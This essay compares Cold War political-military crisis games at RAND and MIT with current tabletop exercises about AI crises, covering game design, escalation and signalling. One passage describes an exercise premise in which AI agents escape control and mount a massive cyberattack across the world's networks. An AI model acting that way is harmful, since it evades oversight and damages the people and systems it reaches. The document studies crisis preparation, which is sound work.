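# Cold War political-military crisis games as a baseline for AI crisis exercises

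## What a political-military crisis game is, and why AI crises are now played

A political-military crisis game is an exercise in which players act as governments in an invented crisis and choose political and military moves. From the mid-1950s to the 1980s, American officials, officers and scholars played many such games about confrontations with the Soviet Union, China and North Vietnam. The format took shape at RAND, a research organization, and spread to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Pentagon. Researchers now use much the same format for crises over advanced artificial intelligence, and officials from the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and France have taken part in these games.

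*On Free-Form Gaming* (Jones, 1985), which draws on some thirty years of running and playing these games at RAND, lists "crisis gaming" and "seminar gaming" as other names for the format. The common version today is the tabletop exercise, a discussion-based game that usually lasts a few hours. Whether these games count as "wargames" depends on the definition. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming program at the Hoover Institution, once published a strict one (human players, rules, consequences, an immersive scenario), but while building an archive of old games she found that it did not match how people had historically used the word.

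### One move through the cycle

A traditional game has two playing teams and a group of umpires, each in its own room. Blue plays the United States and Red plays its adversary. The umpires, known as Control, also play everything else, including allies, intelligence services, the agencies that carry out a team's orders, and the weather. Each team begins with a written scenario and a fact book on the forces available. Jones advised setting the scenario between six months and two years ahead, far enough for new problems to arise but close enough for the players' knowledge to apply. He also wanted it to leave at least two defensible courses of action, preferably all with drawbacks.

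In an invented example, Red has announced that its navy will inspect every tanker passing through a strait that several of Blue's allies depend on for oil. Blue's players, perhaps eight people including a naval officer and a diplomat, argue for three hours while the game clock is stopped. Then they write down their move. Two destroyers will escort a convoy of tankers through the strait. Blue will send Red a private message promising that the destroyers will not fire first. A carrier will put to sea, with orders to head for the strait if Red stops a tanker. Teams need contingent orders like this last one because they cannot know how far Control will advance the clock before they meet again.

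Red writes its move during the same three hours, without knowing Blue's. It pulls the inspection ships back to its coast as a quiet opening for talks. It also sends submarines into the strait in case Blue attacks.

Both papers go to Control, which decides how well each order works and how third parties react. Control may not move a team's forces. Its ruling must seem plausible to the players but need not be the most likely outcome. Jones advised against settling uncertain points by chance, because a random result can divert the game from the problem under study. Suppose Control rules that the convoy gets through, that a frightened ally closes its harbors to Blue's destroyers, and that Blue's private message reaches Red only after the convoy has sailed. Control then moves the clock ahead three days and writes a separate account for each team, containing only what that team's government would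 know.

Blue reads that Red's inspection ships have gone and that sonar has picked up submarines near the tankers. This looks like a navy clearing the water before an attack. Red reads that American destroyers are in the strait, that a carrier has left port, and that a promise not to fire arrived afterward. Both teams meant to leave room for a settlement, but each has some reason to think the other is preparing to fight. They return to their rooms and write their second moves.

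A typical game has three or four such cycles. Each takes the teams three to four hours, and Control about the same time again. A silent observer from Control sits with each team, because players write in haste and may give a vital order one sentence and an afterthought several paragraphs. At the end everyone meets for a critique, where Blue would first learn why the inspection ships had left. The game director goes through the moves in order, the team leaders explain how each situation looked from their side, and the players discuss how much of the game would hold in a real crisis.

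*Political Gaming* (Bloomfield, 1959), an early account by a political scientist who ran games at MIT, reported that nearly all participants thought the closing critique was perhaps the most valuable part of the game. Bloomfield had teams write down their goals and their estimate of the situation before play began, so that their later reasoning could be compared with these notes during the critique. He also doubted the value of holding the critique right after play, since players need time to come out of their roles.

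### Terms for what happens between the teams

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, and both sides have escalated a little in the strait. A signal is an act or message meant to tell the other side what the sender wants or is ready to do. Red withdrew its ships as a signal, and Blue misread it. A threshold is a line that both sides can recognize, and crossing it changes what each expects next. The first shot at a warship would cross a threshold.

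The firebreak is the gap between conventional and nuclear weapons, which strategists treated as a point where escalation could stop. Mutual vulnerability means that each side can devastate the other even if the other strikes first. Players who believed in mutual vulnerability already had a reason to be cautious, so scenario writers did not need to supply one.

### Free-form and rigid games

The strait game is free-form, meaning that players may attempt any plausible move and umpires judge the result. In a rigid game, rules fix the permitted moves and their results in advance. In a rigid version of the strait game, Blue would pick from a list (escort, blockade, protest) and a table or formula would give the outcome. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, call free-form games "qualitative" and rigid games "quantitative", and trace the contrast to two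 rival games at RAND in the 1950s.

Neither type is clearly better. In *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming*, Shubik and Brewer (1971) objected that free-form games are unscientific because nobody can replicate them, and that players in rigid games normally cannot explore a branch the designers left out. The strait case illustrates both problems. Analysts could run a rigid version a hundred times and tabulate the endings, which they could not do with eight busy officials in a room. But if the designers had left "withdraw the inspection ships" off Red's list, the misunderstanding that made the game instructive could not have occurred. The Cold War crisis games and the current AI exercises are mostly free-form, so the objection about replication applies to most of the evidence they produce.

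Games also differ in purpose. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) separate games that educate and train from games that answer a question. Jones pointed out that a training exercise presupposes that someone already knows the correct procedure and the players only need to practice it. Free-form games suit a looser kind of education, in which an official has to run an agency through a crisis while dealing with the rest of the government.

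Crisis games are harder to defend as analysis than as education. Bloomfield thought their educational success was beyond dispute but their value for research and policy planning was much more controversial. Goldhamer and Speier, who had worked on RAND's early games, were more hopeful. Their *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (1959) lists among the benefits of games the chance to test a strategy before real events do. A game's purpose matters to anyone reading the record later, because a game can teach its players a great deal and still end in a way that no real crisis would.

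### What a game can show, and what a single play cannot

Free-form games are good at revealing options and considerations that planners had overlooked. Jones gave the example of a group studying nuclear attack options, which it might rank by military effect when working on paper. The same people might find in a game with negotiations under way that the timing of a strike, or the message it sends, matters more.

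Crisis games are also good at exposing misreadings, because anyone can compare the two teams' papers afterward to see what Red meant and what Blue understood. They also bring out players' reasons. Panda and Reddie find much of a game's value in how and why players decide, especially when organizers run it only once or twice. Some of those reasons come from the role a player is assigned. Jones observed that players acting as military advisers gave advice closely resembling what the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had given in similar real crises.

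Researchers can study players' reasoning only if someone wrote it down. Schneider told the Hoover Institution that reports from the 1960s drew on stenographers' verbatim notes, while most later reports are polished summaries, often written with a sponsor in mind. Some older games are therefore better evidence of how players reasoned than newer ones.

Nobody can get a probability from a single play. If the strait crisis ends without a shot, that result is compatible with almost any underlying chance of shooting. Even four quiet endings in a row would prove little. They would happen one time in sixteen if the true chance of shooting were one in two, and about one time in three if it were one in four.

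More plays help with this problem, but they are still not fair samples of what real governments would do, although the arithmetic treats them that way. Control chose situations that would be instructive. Players who return for a second game have learned from the first, while new players bring different habits, so Jones thought strict comparison across a series impossible. Bloomfield worried that Americans, however well they acted, would not react as Soviet leaders would. A sponsor can also bias a game. Jones described games run to demonstrate a strategy that worked only against an incredibly stupid opponent, and the strategy's backers then cited those games as proof.

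Comparisons between plays stand on firmer ground than the raw counts. Hogan and Brennen had language models play the leaders of two fictional countries in a territorial dispute, twenty times for each combination of temperaments. Armed conflict broke out once when both leaders were doves, four times when one was a hawk, and fourteen times when both were. They warned against putting much weight on the raw probabilities, but the direction of the effect is plain. Distortions common to all sixty runs should partly cancel out when one group of runs is set against another. (Panda and Reddie would add that such runs are evidence about language models, and not about people.)

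Some designers have built human-played games to be repeated. In *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, Niblack and Kanter (1990) designed a crisis game that they could rerun with key variables changed, which they noted was not typical of the genre. Schneider's team ran one crisis game for three years with 580 players, a scale that most Cold War games did not approach.

Games do occasionally seem to predict events. Bloomfield recalled that MIT students in 1958 anticipated the revolt of French settlers and soldiers in Algeria, a move the umpires had doubted was plausible. The episode suggests that umpires can be too conservative, but without a count of the forecasts that failed, it is weak evidence of how far to trust the next one.

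### AI crises, and the appeal of the Cold War model

In current exercises, an "AI crisis" usually means one of four things. The most familiar is a rival's apparent lead. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND scenario that opens with intelligence that China has a $200 billion program to reach AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most intellectual work) within twelve months. Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to advanced AI, follows a similar contest over years of game time.

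A crisis can also start with sabotage of a rival's program or the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies the weights has the model. The fourth kind of crisis starts with an AI system out of control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a companion report from the same series of "Day After AGI" exercises, describes a game in which players faced a massive cyberattack from an unknown source, which turned out to be the work of AI agents spreading through the world's networks.

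Related exercises cover misuse of AI by criminals or terrorists. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior German, Dutch and French officials played cabinet members while criminals exploited a fictional government-backed model. Leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have also been working through how the public and Washington might turn on them after a disaster, according to Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a 'catastrophic' event insiders call inevitable* (2026), which relayed reporting by Axios.

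Planners borrow the Cold War format for AI crises because, like the nuclear strategists before them, they have few real cases to study. Panda and Reddie write that those strategists took up gaming because no two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war. The United States had dropped two atomic bombs, but on a country that had none. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, reports a real flare-up between the two countries, but one near miss is little to generalize from, and no government has yet had to manage a crisis on the scale these exercises describe. Smith and colleagues expect the American government to work out much of its AGI policy in response to particular incidents, because the effects of AGI are potentially so large and their form so uncertain. If so, rehearsing such incidents is a sensible way to prepare.

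One weakness in the parallel is that players know less about AI than Cold War players knew about nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union. Cold War players had never seen a nuclear war, but they knew what a hydrogen bomb does because both superpowers had tested them. Players in the RAND exercise on the Chinese program had to judge whether the technical claims they were given were even true. Before anyone had played an AI crisis, Jones recommended free-form games for confrontations in which people already know something about the actors and how they tend to behave. That roughly describes the Soviet Union then and China now, but not the AI agents in the cyberattack scenario, whose motives nobody in the story knows. No team plays these agents, so the designers have to make up their conduct. Players can therefore learn a good deal about how their own government might respond, but very little about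 what such agents would do.

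## RAND's two rival Cold War games, 1954–56

The split between rigid and free-form play came from two rival games at RAND. Mathematicians built the first, which they called the "Cold War Game", and gave it fixed rules that they hoped would make the results scientific. The social scientists thought the design ridiculous and built a rival, defiantly giving it the same name. Players went to nuclear war more than once in the first game but never in the second. Emery (2021), in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, argues from RAND's archives that the second game restrained its players because it engaged their emotions.

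### Nineteen countries on open boards

Olaf Helmer, one of the mathematicians behind the first game, saw it as a substitute for real experiments. Nobody could bomb armies and factories to find out what would happen, so RAND would build a model and simulate the bombing. If one player followed a set American strategy and the others reacted as real countries would, the game's outcome should predict where the strategy would lead. Helmer wanted political experts to help set up the model and then keep their intuition out of the game. A player was to behave like "an analogue computer", taking in stimuli and giving back decisions.

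Play lasted two weeks and covered nineteen countries. The designers had considered one player per country but gave each player a "power focus" instead, so that a small group could manage all nineteen. Players traded in five commodities, negotiated alliances and tried to gain control of more countries. They could also use underground organizations to call strikes or overthrow a government. The military rules covered foreign bases, peacetime deployments, and conventional and atomic war.

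The players tracked all this on boards that everyone in the room could see. Staff at the laboratory where they played objected that open boards turned the exercise into "just a game" and left the referees unable to control who knew what. Open boards also made it hard for a player to misjudge a rival's forces, a mistake governments often make in real crises.

In one early round, the United States and the Soviet Union began by using hydrogen bombs, and a third player, representing a "synthetic Middle East", then occupied both countries. The final round began in the players' present, covered about two years of game time and ended when atomic war broke out. RAND recorded the two weeks of play, but Emery found that it no longer had a machine that could play the 1954 recordings. Whatever the players said as they launched can't be heard for now, and he admits that their reasons are uncertain.

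### Did the rules reward striking first?

A rule sheet from 1955, which Emery reprints, fixed what a hydrogen-bomb attack did to its target:

| Attack | Capital lost | Population lost | Military forces lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: attacker not yet hit that year, and target not hit the year before | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Level 2: otherwise | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Level 3: all cases | 60% | 40% | 30% |

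A quarter of the target's effective population also had to spend the next year on emergency service. If several attacks hit a country in one year, only the worst counted.

The sheet does not define the levels, and the labels are odd because the first two rows apply in different circumstances while the third applies in all cases. The first two rows probably describe an ordinary attack and the third a heavier one. On that reading, suppose two equal countries, A and B, each have 100 units of capital, population and forces. A strikes first with an ordinary attack, which leaves B with 50 units of capital, 70 of population and 70 of forces. B hits back the same year, but the second row applies because B has already been attacked, so A keeps 70 units of capital, 85 of population and 85 of forces. If B had struck first, the results would have been reversed. The country that struck first therefore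 ended up with 20 more units of capital and 15 more each of population and forces than the other.

Peace was still better than striking first or being struck first. Suppose A is certain that B would answer any attack. Striking now costs A 30 units of capital, while waiting costs 50 if B attacks and nothing if B does not. Striking therefore saves capital on average only if A puts the chance of B's attack above 60 percent (30 divided by 50). For population and forces, the threshold is 50 percent. A player had good reason to launch only when fairly sure that the other was about to do so.

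That reasoning assumes that players wanted to keep their countries intact. A player who mainly wanted to beat B could gain by attacking even when B was no threat, because the exchange turned equality into a lead of 70 to 50 in capital and 85 to 70 in forces. But a third country that stayed out still had 100 of everything, which may be how the synthetic Middle East came to occupy both superpowers. With the heavier attack, moving first gave no advantage, since each country ended with 40, 60 and 70.

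So the rules did reward striking first in an ordinary exchange, but only for players who expected war anyway or cared more about the rival's position than their own. They also made nuclear war survivable by capping each country's losses at 60 percent of its capital and 40 percent of its people per year, however many bombs fell on it.

It is unclear whether these figures led the players to launch, because they may have used an earlier version of the table. Minutes from May 1954 record the opening bombings, and Helmer had described the final round in a memorandum by January 1955.

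### The social scientists' reply

Members of RAND's Social Science Division attacked the first game for its unrealistic politics. Helmer replied that he had never aimed at realism in detail. The one political scientist among the players complained that the game left no room for real political action, a charge Helmer thought would be devastating if it were true. He answered that the players had spent their time on threats, bribes, intrigue and subversion. Another RAND mathematician, Robert Specht, saw that the designers had to trade realism against the ability to repeat a game. (The designers of Intelligence Rising faced the same choice some sixty years later.)

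Hans Speier, head of the Social Science Division, and his colleague Herbert Goldhamer led the work on the rival game. In *The Night Watchman*, a study of Speier's career, Bessner (2013) attributes their impatience with the mathematicians partly to their experience. Speier had worked for several American agencies during the Second World War, and Goldhamer had taken part in the Korean armistice talks. Both had seen officials make decisions for reasons that no calculation of power would capture. Speier thought game theory useful but called its insights "nonsense" when taken alone.

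Bessner also traces the game to Weimar Germany, where Speier's teacher, the sociologist Karl Mannheim, wanted to train future democrats by having them respond to current events as politicians would. Bessner infers this influence from the close resemblance and does not cite any statement by Speier that he was copying Mannheim. Another source was RAND itself, where researchers throughout the organization used games. Bessner's later article *Organizing Complexity* takes the social scientists' choice of a game as a sign that they had learned something from the colleagues they were arguing with.

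They played four rounds between February 1955 and April 1956. The first two lasted a few days each and served mainly to work out the game's design. The third took four weeks in the summer of 1955, with a dozen RAND staff giving it about half their time. The fourth, in April 1956, took a month, with thirteen people from RAND and the State Department working on it almost full time.

The fourth round had American, Soviet and Western European teams. Edward Page, a Foreign Service officer, played on the Soviet side with two RAND specialists. Another State Department official joined the American team, and a third refereed with Speier. According to Goldhamer and Speier, every player had lived for a time in the country he represented and knew many members of its ruling groups. Economists and physicists, including the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, were available to answer technical questions.

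Players wrote down each move, dated it and stated which governments would learn of it. The referees could overrule that last choice, and might leak part of a move to the other side or pass on a false version. They also rejected moves that a real government could not have made because of its laws or a lack of weapons, though the player could argue the point. The written rules allowed a referee to demand a player's reasons, but Bessner describes written justification as compulsory. After a sequence had played out, the referees could return to an earlier date and try a different move from there.

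A separate team played Nature, introducing events that no government controls, such as famines, riots, inventions and the deaths of important people. Bloomfield described the team's job as "stirring up the mud when things got slow". Goldhamer thought that without such events the game would represent only what governments choose to do.

Goldhamer wrote in his 1954 proposal that the point of the game was to clarify ideas by discussing each move, and he accepted that play would be slow. He did not at first expect to test strategies with it, but by 1959 he and Speier were more hopeful about doing so. The rules left some room for such tests, since the American team could pursue whatever policy it thought best while the other teams had to do what they believed their governments would do.

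In the fourth round the Soviet team modernized its forces while keeping its foreign policy outwardly peaceful. This gave the Western teams more trouble than threats might have. European governments in the game would not spend heavily on defense until someone convinced them that NATO's weapons and tactics made sense. Players on both Western teams also became more aware of how many Europeans an atomic war would kill. The French team's changing governments and wavering commitments exasperated the Americans. These quarrels led to an analysis of when the United States might share nuclear weapons with its allies, which the organizers judged one of the most useful products of the game. Bloomfield noted that the same round anticipated a split within NATO over using force against Nasser's Egypt, shortly before newspapers reported the real one.

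No team used a nuclear weapon in any of the four rounds.

### Why one game went nuclear and the other did not

W. P. Davison, a RAND social scientist, wrote in a 1958 summary that players of the social scientists' game felt a "sense of crushing responsibility" that sometimes left them exhausted. They quickly saw what an ill-advised move might lead to, and many became extremely cautious. Players who had called for "bold, imaginative policies" in print or in the classroom and criticized Western leaders as timid found themselves acting just as timidly. Davison added that they judged real foreign policy differently afterward.

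Emery uses this account to argue that the players of the second game made moral choices, even though RAND's analysts almost never discussed nuclear weapons in moral terms and he found no explicit moral argument in the records of either game. In his view, the realistic setting made the players feel the weight of their decisions, which led them to consider the people their moves would kill. He draws on Aristotle for the idea that good judgment depends on the particulars of a case, and on Hume for the idea that moral judgment needs sympathy with others. The mathematicians had removed the particulars from their game. A player who destroyed half a country's capital was applying a percentage, and Emery thinks nothing in the game prompted him to imagine the result.

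The best evidence for this is Davison's remark about the advocates of boldness. It compares the same people inside and outside the game, so the social scientists' having recruited cautious players can't explain it. But Davison worked in the division that built the game, and a person can favor a bold foreign policy without favoring a nuclear strike. There is also no matching testimony from the mathematicians' players, so we don't know how they felt when they launched.

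The two games differed in their players and rules as well as their realism. The social scientists' game had diplomats and people who had lived in the countries they played, while the other, by Helmer's account, had a single political scientist. In the fourth round of the social scientists' game, two of the three teams had orders to behave as their governments probably would. No government had used a nuclear weapon since 1945, so some of the restraint came from the instructions. The American team had no such orders and still launched no nuclear weapons, which supports Emery's argument. But it is not clear that the team ever had a reason to launch, since the Soviet team had avoided any sensational aggression.

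Bloomfield saw that much depends on the opening problem, and warned that a game about a place like Berlin or Formosa (Taiwan) might end in five minutes if one side had no real alternative to committing its strategic forces. None of the four rounds put players in that position, so they provide little evidence of what players would have done there. The sample is also small, and two of the rounds were largely rehearsals. Emery gives no total for the mathematicians' rounds, so the rates for the two games cannot be compared.

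Ordinary deterrence is the most serious rival explanation. Emery argues that if fear of retaliation were enough to produce restraint, players in both games should have shown it. But this holds only if retaliation was equally frightening in both. If the mathematicians' players used anything like the 1955 table, a country that struck first and took a blow in return kept 70 percent of its capital and 85 percent of its people. The other game had no table limiting the damage, so players relied on their own knowledge of what hydrogen bombs do to cities. A purely selfish player could reasonably launch in the first game and hold back in the second. Emery allows that self-interest is at least as plausible a reason for restraint as ethics, but concludes that the contrast between the games leaves room for emotion.

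We can't tell from Davison's account which explanation is right, because dread of "awful consequences" could be concern for the victims, fear for one's own side, or both. The comparison makes it likely that a game's design affects how readily players use nuclear weapons, but it does not show which part of the design matters. Senior players in MIT's later games, which used the social scientists' format, also mostly held back, but those games too tested only the format as a whole. A proper test would give similar players the same crisis and change only how the game presents the consequences. Bloomfield suggested something close to this in 1959, when he proposed running games simultaneously and comparing how they ended.

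### From Santa Monica to the Pentagon

Helmer's colleagues got no firm findings about the Cold War from their game, and RAND went on to games that relied more on computers. The idea of a quantified political game survived at Northwestern University, where Harold Guetzkow gave teams numerical resources and invented countries so that players would respond to the structure of the situation rather than to their ideas about Russians.

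The social scientists' game spread further, mostly because its makers kept presenting it to others. Speier described it at a summer institute in Denver in 1956 and at a research center at Stanford the following year. Goldhamer lectured on it at the Army War College, and their colleague Joseph Goldsen promoted it at Yale and Princeton. One of the State Department officials who played in the fourth round was so impressed that by 1958 the department was considering the game for its Foreign Service Institute, which trained diplomats.

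MIT got the game directly from RAND. Davison went there as a visiting professor and ran a game that caught the attention of Bloomfield, who had worked at the State Department. Paul Kecskemeti, who had helped write the rules of the RAND game and played in it, then helped Bloomfield design one. *Three Experiments in Political Gaming* (1959), an early report on the MIT games, reports that Kecskemeti attended the first one for senior players, held at Endicott House in the fall of 1958. Scholars and officials spent three days there on a crisis that began with a coup against the government of Poland. They formed ten teams, some representing whole regions, because the organizers expected the dispute to reach the United Nations. Bloomfield feared that this sort of crisis could end a game in minutes, but he reported that it did not have to lead to fighting if the teams acted as their governments probably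 would. Columbia and West Point soon had their own games.

RAND's analysts eventually decided that the game took too much time from their other work. In 1960 MIT held a second game for senior players, about a crisis in the Middle East. Henry Rowen, a former RAND researcher who had become a Pentagon aide, told Defense Department officials about it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff already had a Joint War Games Agency, and according to Bessner it adopted the political game on Rowen's recommendation.

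## RAND's three European crisis games of the early 1960s

RAND's analysts had given up the social scientists' game because it took too much time, but in the early 1960s some of them returned to political gaming with shorter designs. Averch and Lavin (1964), in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, describe three games about invented confrontations with the Soviet Union in Europe, set between 1966 and 1969. Players could escalate to limited war, with conventional or tactical nuclear weapons, or to general war. In all three games Blue tended to start with small steps and then make large jumps. Averch and Lavin wanted to know how much of this pattern would occur in a real crisis and how much came from the design of the games.

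The Air Force paid for the work, partly to learn what forces a crisis might require. William Jones designed the procedures. The participants included Olaf Helmer, one of the mathematicians behind RAND's first Cold War game, and Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND strategist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers. The memorandum covers method and leaves detailed results to later reports, so it describes general patterns but few individual moves. It does not record how far each game escalated or whether any team used a nuclear weapon.

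### Two afternoons, five mornings, two weeks

The North Flank Exercise took only two afternoons so that busy people could attend. Five players on Blue represented the United States and Norway, and five on Red represented the Soviet Union. Each team met privately for about an hour to write contingency plans. Both teams then revealed their plans in a joint seminar, and Control ruled on what had happened.

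An hour proved too short. The team captains were reluctant to impose a position, and five people with different views could not merge them into one plan. Teams also heard each other's plans in the seminar, which unrealistically influenced what they planned next in private. Averch and Lavin thought the worst fault was that the game drifted toward evaluating how military forces would perform, while nothing in it represented the political leaders who would have to decide how to use them.

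For the Central Front Exercise, RAND extended play to five successive mornings and made each captain responsible for getting a single decision from the team, usually by a vote. Teams now sent their plans to Control. They could write to each other, but Control screened the messages and could refuse to deliver them. A member of Control sat with each team to record its arguments, including minority views, and spoke for the team's allies.

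The new design had its own faults. Both teams planned at the same time for a period Control had chosen. If Control then moved the clock forward more than a little, players objected that a real government would have revised its plan as news came in. Players also had too little time for research or outside advice. Control held back information that governments would have had, so some of the teams' misreadings of each other lasted longer than seemed natural.

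The South Flank Exercise ran for two weeks, with Blue and Red meeting on alternate mornings. Each team could now respond directly to the other's last move and had time between sessions to look things up. Jones later wrote that this "ping-pong" schedule gives a more focused game but wastes players' time. RAND also split Blue into a political section, with a President and a Secretary of State, and a military section, with a Secretary of Defense and a Chief of Staff. The political section had the final say. The two sections could communicate only in writing, through Control, or in formal conferences with someone from Control present.

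Averch and Lavin were pleased with this design, but separating the political and military sections caused problems. The military section learned about Red only through Control and its own political leaders, while the political section could not get military facts quickly. Averch and Lavin (1965) went on to argue in *Dilemmas in the Politico-Military Conduct of Escalating Crises* that the two kinds of section differ so much in responsibilities, perceptions and style that actions stop matching decisions. Slow, screened messages probably made this worse, but they can't be the whole explanation, because Jones found that advisory subteams came to see a crisis differently even when Control gave them identical information.

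### What each side was fighting over

RAND set all three crises in places that the United States had publicly promised to defend and where it had vital interests, but where its forces were at a clear local disadvantage. Blue cared less about the strip of territory or legal point in dispute than about what its response would show about American strength and will. It insisted on restoring the pre-crisis situation before negotiating, because if Red handed territory back as an inducement to talk, Blue would appear to have recovered it by Red's permission. Blue also feared that Red would use a cease-fire to consolidate its position.

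Red used the local fighting to pressure NATO, writing to America's main allies about the danger of a wider war and asking them to urge Washington to retreat. Red was willing to settle for small gains, and it seemed ready to withdraw once Blue had made clear that it would accept very heavy losses. But Blue found that willingness hard to convey. The scenarios assumed mutual vulnerability, so a general war would also have endangered the country threatening it.

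The choice of locations shaped what the Air Force learned. In game after game, Blue's leaders wanted to expand local forces quickly, and Averch and Lavin recommended planning for rapid reinforcement and stocking heavy equipment in advance. That may have been good advice, but Blue's players were bound to want reinforcements because every scenario began with their side locally weaker.

### Small steps or a large jump

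Blue's players disagreed about escalation more than about any other issue. Some favored what RAND called "continuous" escalation, in which Blue would add as little as it could, at each point in the crisis, to what it was already doing. Others favored what RAND called "quantum" escalation, a sudden jump large enough that Red could not calculate the risk of going further.

The players who wanted small steps made four arguments:

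- Blue could send signals and test Red's intentions while the level of violence was still fairly low.
- If a signal failed, Blue could try the next smallest increase, which would preserve its options and help prevent miscalculation.
- Small steps would change Red's interest in the crisis least.
- Red would have more opportunities to back down.

Their opponents answered that small steps are predictable, so Red could anticipate each one and prepare a counter. Red's local advantage also made it easy to match each step. Blue would then be competing at the levels where it was weakest.

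Whether predictability helps depends on the opponent. A Red team that wants to avoid a larger war and is unsure how committed Blue is can use the warning to stop, while one that has already decided to match whatever Blue does can use it to prepare. Blue had few ways to find out which kind it faced.

Blue's players compromised by agreeing to try gradual escalation at lower levels of violence and, if it failed, switch to sudden escalation at higher ones. (The Blue team in the Central Front Exercise never reached a consensus.) The compromise worked badly. After Red matched several small moves, Blue decided that more pressure at that level would be useless and sharply increased the violence without testing Red's intentions any further. Blue often applied too little pressure at low levels and too much at high ones, which Averch and Lavin also blamed on the locale and the poor communications.

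Blue thus lost much of the benefit of each approach. It abandoned small steps before learning much about Red from them, and it took a large step only after both sides had committed their prestige over several rounds.

When both sides were vulnerable, a jump would frighten an opponent who matched everything Blue did only if that opponent believed Blue would use force far out of proportion to its interests. Blue therefore had to seem irrational. In discussing this difficulty, Averch and Lavin cite Ellsberg's 1959 lecture "The Political Uses of Madness", which used Hitler's diplomacy as its example. Blue's players tried some apparently irrational moves, but Red tended to dismiss them as bluff. Larger and faster jumps might have been more convincing, but they would have risked wrecking the interests Blue was trying to protect.

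Outside the games, the case for gradual pressure prevailed for a time. In *Coercive Diplomacy* (2002), Ellsberg describes Bundy and McNamara, two of the president's leading advisers, as ardent advocates of the "graduated" bombing of North Vietnam that began in 1965.

### Why Red matched every step

Red had an easier problem and rarely argued about doctrine. The situation had already changed in its favor, so it only had to resist Blue's attempts to reverse the change. It answered each Blue move with one of similar or sometimes lesser weight, a policy that Averch and Lavin call tit-for-tat. Red could follow this policy without predicting Blue's next move, so the uncertainty that sudden escalation was supposed to create hardly mattered to it. It could also tell the world that Blue was the aggressor and that Red was doing the minimum needed to protect its interests.

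If Blue sends a battalion to the disputed area and Red matches it, both sides run a greater risk, but Red still holds whatever it had taken. However many battalions the two sides add, a draw leaves Red ahead. By matching Blue, Red also signaled that it cared about the crisis as much as Blue did, and a Blue team that believed this might have given up.

Blue would not retreat because it thought a defeat in Europe would shift the balance of power. Small steps were not working, so it took large ones, and Red, which wanted only small gains, was drawn into a far bigger conflict. Averch and Lavin concluded that tit-for-tat had come to mean choosing rapid escalation. A Red team that had foreseen this might have dropped tit-for-tat.

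Real Soviet leaders had behaved more cautiously than Red. Averch and Lavin knew of no crisis in which the Soviet Union had persisted as long as Red did, and they noted that it had not responded to American pressure over Cuba by pressuring Berlin. They thought a more confident Soviet Union might act like Red in the future. But they conceded that Red teams were usually unable to simulate the values of Soviet leaders, and suggested adding experts on the Soviet Union to the team.

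This matters for Blue's record too, since Blue escalated largely because Red kept matching its moves. The games are decent evidence of how American analysts would handle an opponent who matched every step, but poor evidence that the Soviet Union would have done so.

### Notes, threats and ways out

Soft and firm signals both caused problems. When a team sent a diplomatic note without a military move, the other side tended to take it as a sign of weakness. When a team sent a firm note along with a resolute military move, the other side inferred that the team was ready to escalate. Some of the purely diplomatic moves did come from weakness, but the recipients had little opportunity to find out which. Waiting was no safer, because teams that waited often lost options they wanted to keep.

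Both teams began sending a note with every military action, explaining what they had done and why. Averch and Lavin thought this made sense outside the game too, because combining force with diplomacy shows that a government does not feel weak but will still negotiate, and it leaves the next decision to the adversary. The teams also timed these notes to forestall countermoves and maximize surprise, which is unlikely to have helped the recipients trust them. They often used the "hot line", the teletype link between Washington and Moscow. Averch and Lavin wondered whether governments should reserve it for honest questions and answers, so that it would still be useful on the brink of nuclear war.

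The teams usually kept their threats general. They would warn that the risk of general war would soon overshadow the local dispute, but they seldom named a particular military action and a deadline. Some players favored ultimatums because a government that carries out a specific threat proves that it is serious. Others objected that an ultimatum commits the prestige of both sides, since one must carry out the threat and the other must defy it. A specific threat also invites a specific counterthreat and removes uncertainty that might itself deter. National leaders probably find vague threats easier to make, and a precise one can commit a country more deeply than it intends. These objections are reasonable, but vagueness hurt Blue, because Red needed to learn that Blue would accept severe consequences to restore the old situation, and a general warning about war did little to convince it.

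Neither side offered the other a way to back down without losing face. In the North Flank and Central Front exercises, Red had seized territory or tried to change the legal status of Berlin, so a settlement that spared it embarrassment would probably have let it keep its gains. Red never recognized that Blue could accept only a return to the way things had been.

Averch and Lavin did not blame the lack of face-saving offers only on the games. Public offers of this kind seemed rare in real crises too, and the United States did not appear to have made one over Cuba. They did not know that Kennedy had privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, which his aides kept secret for years. Their claim about public offers still holds, but a game without private channels could not have produced such a deal.

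### A country that did not reply

An exchange in the South Flank Exercise shows how the screened messages and Control's double role affected play. The crisis began as a quarrel between two smaller countries, which Averch and Lavin do not name. Red had not attacked anyone but was trying to exploit the quarrel. Early on, Blue offered to use its influence with one of the smaller countries to get Red something it wanted if Red would restrain the countries it had been aiding. Blue thought it could make this offer because Red was not yet directly involved and had no face to save. Blue was unwilling to make a public concession that let Red appear to have won something.

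The crisis escalated anyway. Red did not ask for a way to back down without losing face and appeared willing to escalate further. Blue's political section concluded that any face-saving gesture would fail and might make matters worse by looking weak.

At one point, however, Red told Control that it was willing to yield to Blue's terms for negotiation. It did so after learning that a smaller country, whose position was important to both sides, was wavering in its loyalties. Blue had sent the same country a note and learned that it had not replied. Both reports came from Control, which was playing the country. Because Control knew both teams' plans, it could not choose as a government with partial information would, so it settled on silence and wavering as the only reasonable answers. Both teams treated these answers as real information, and Blue drew conclusions from the silence and took actions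 that it might otherwise have avoided.

Control then changed the country's behavior so that the exercise could continue. Both teams' inferences were wrong only because of this later change. Averch and Lavin considered the change legitimate given the limited resources, though it made the exercise less realistic.

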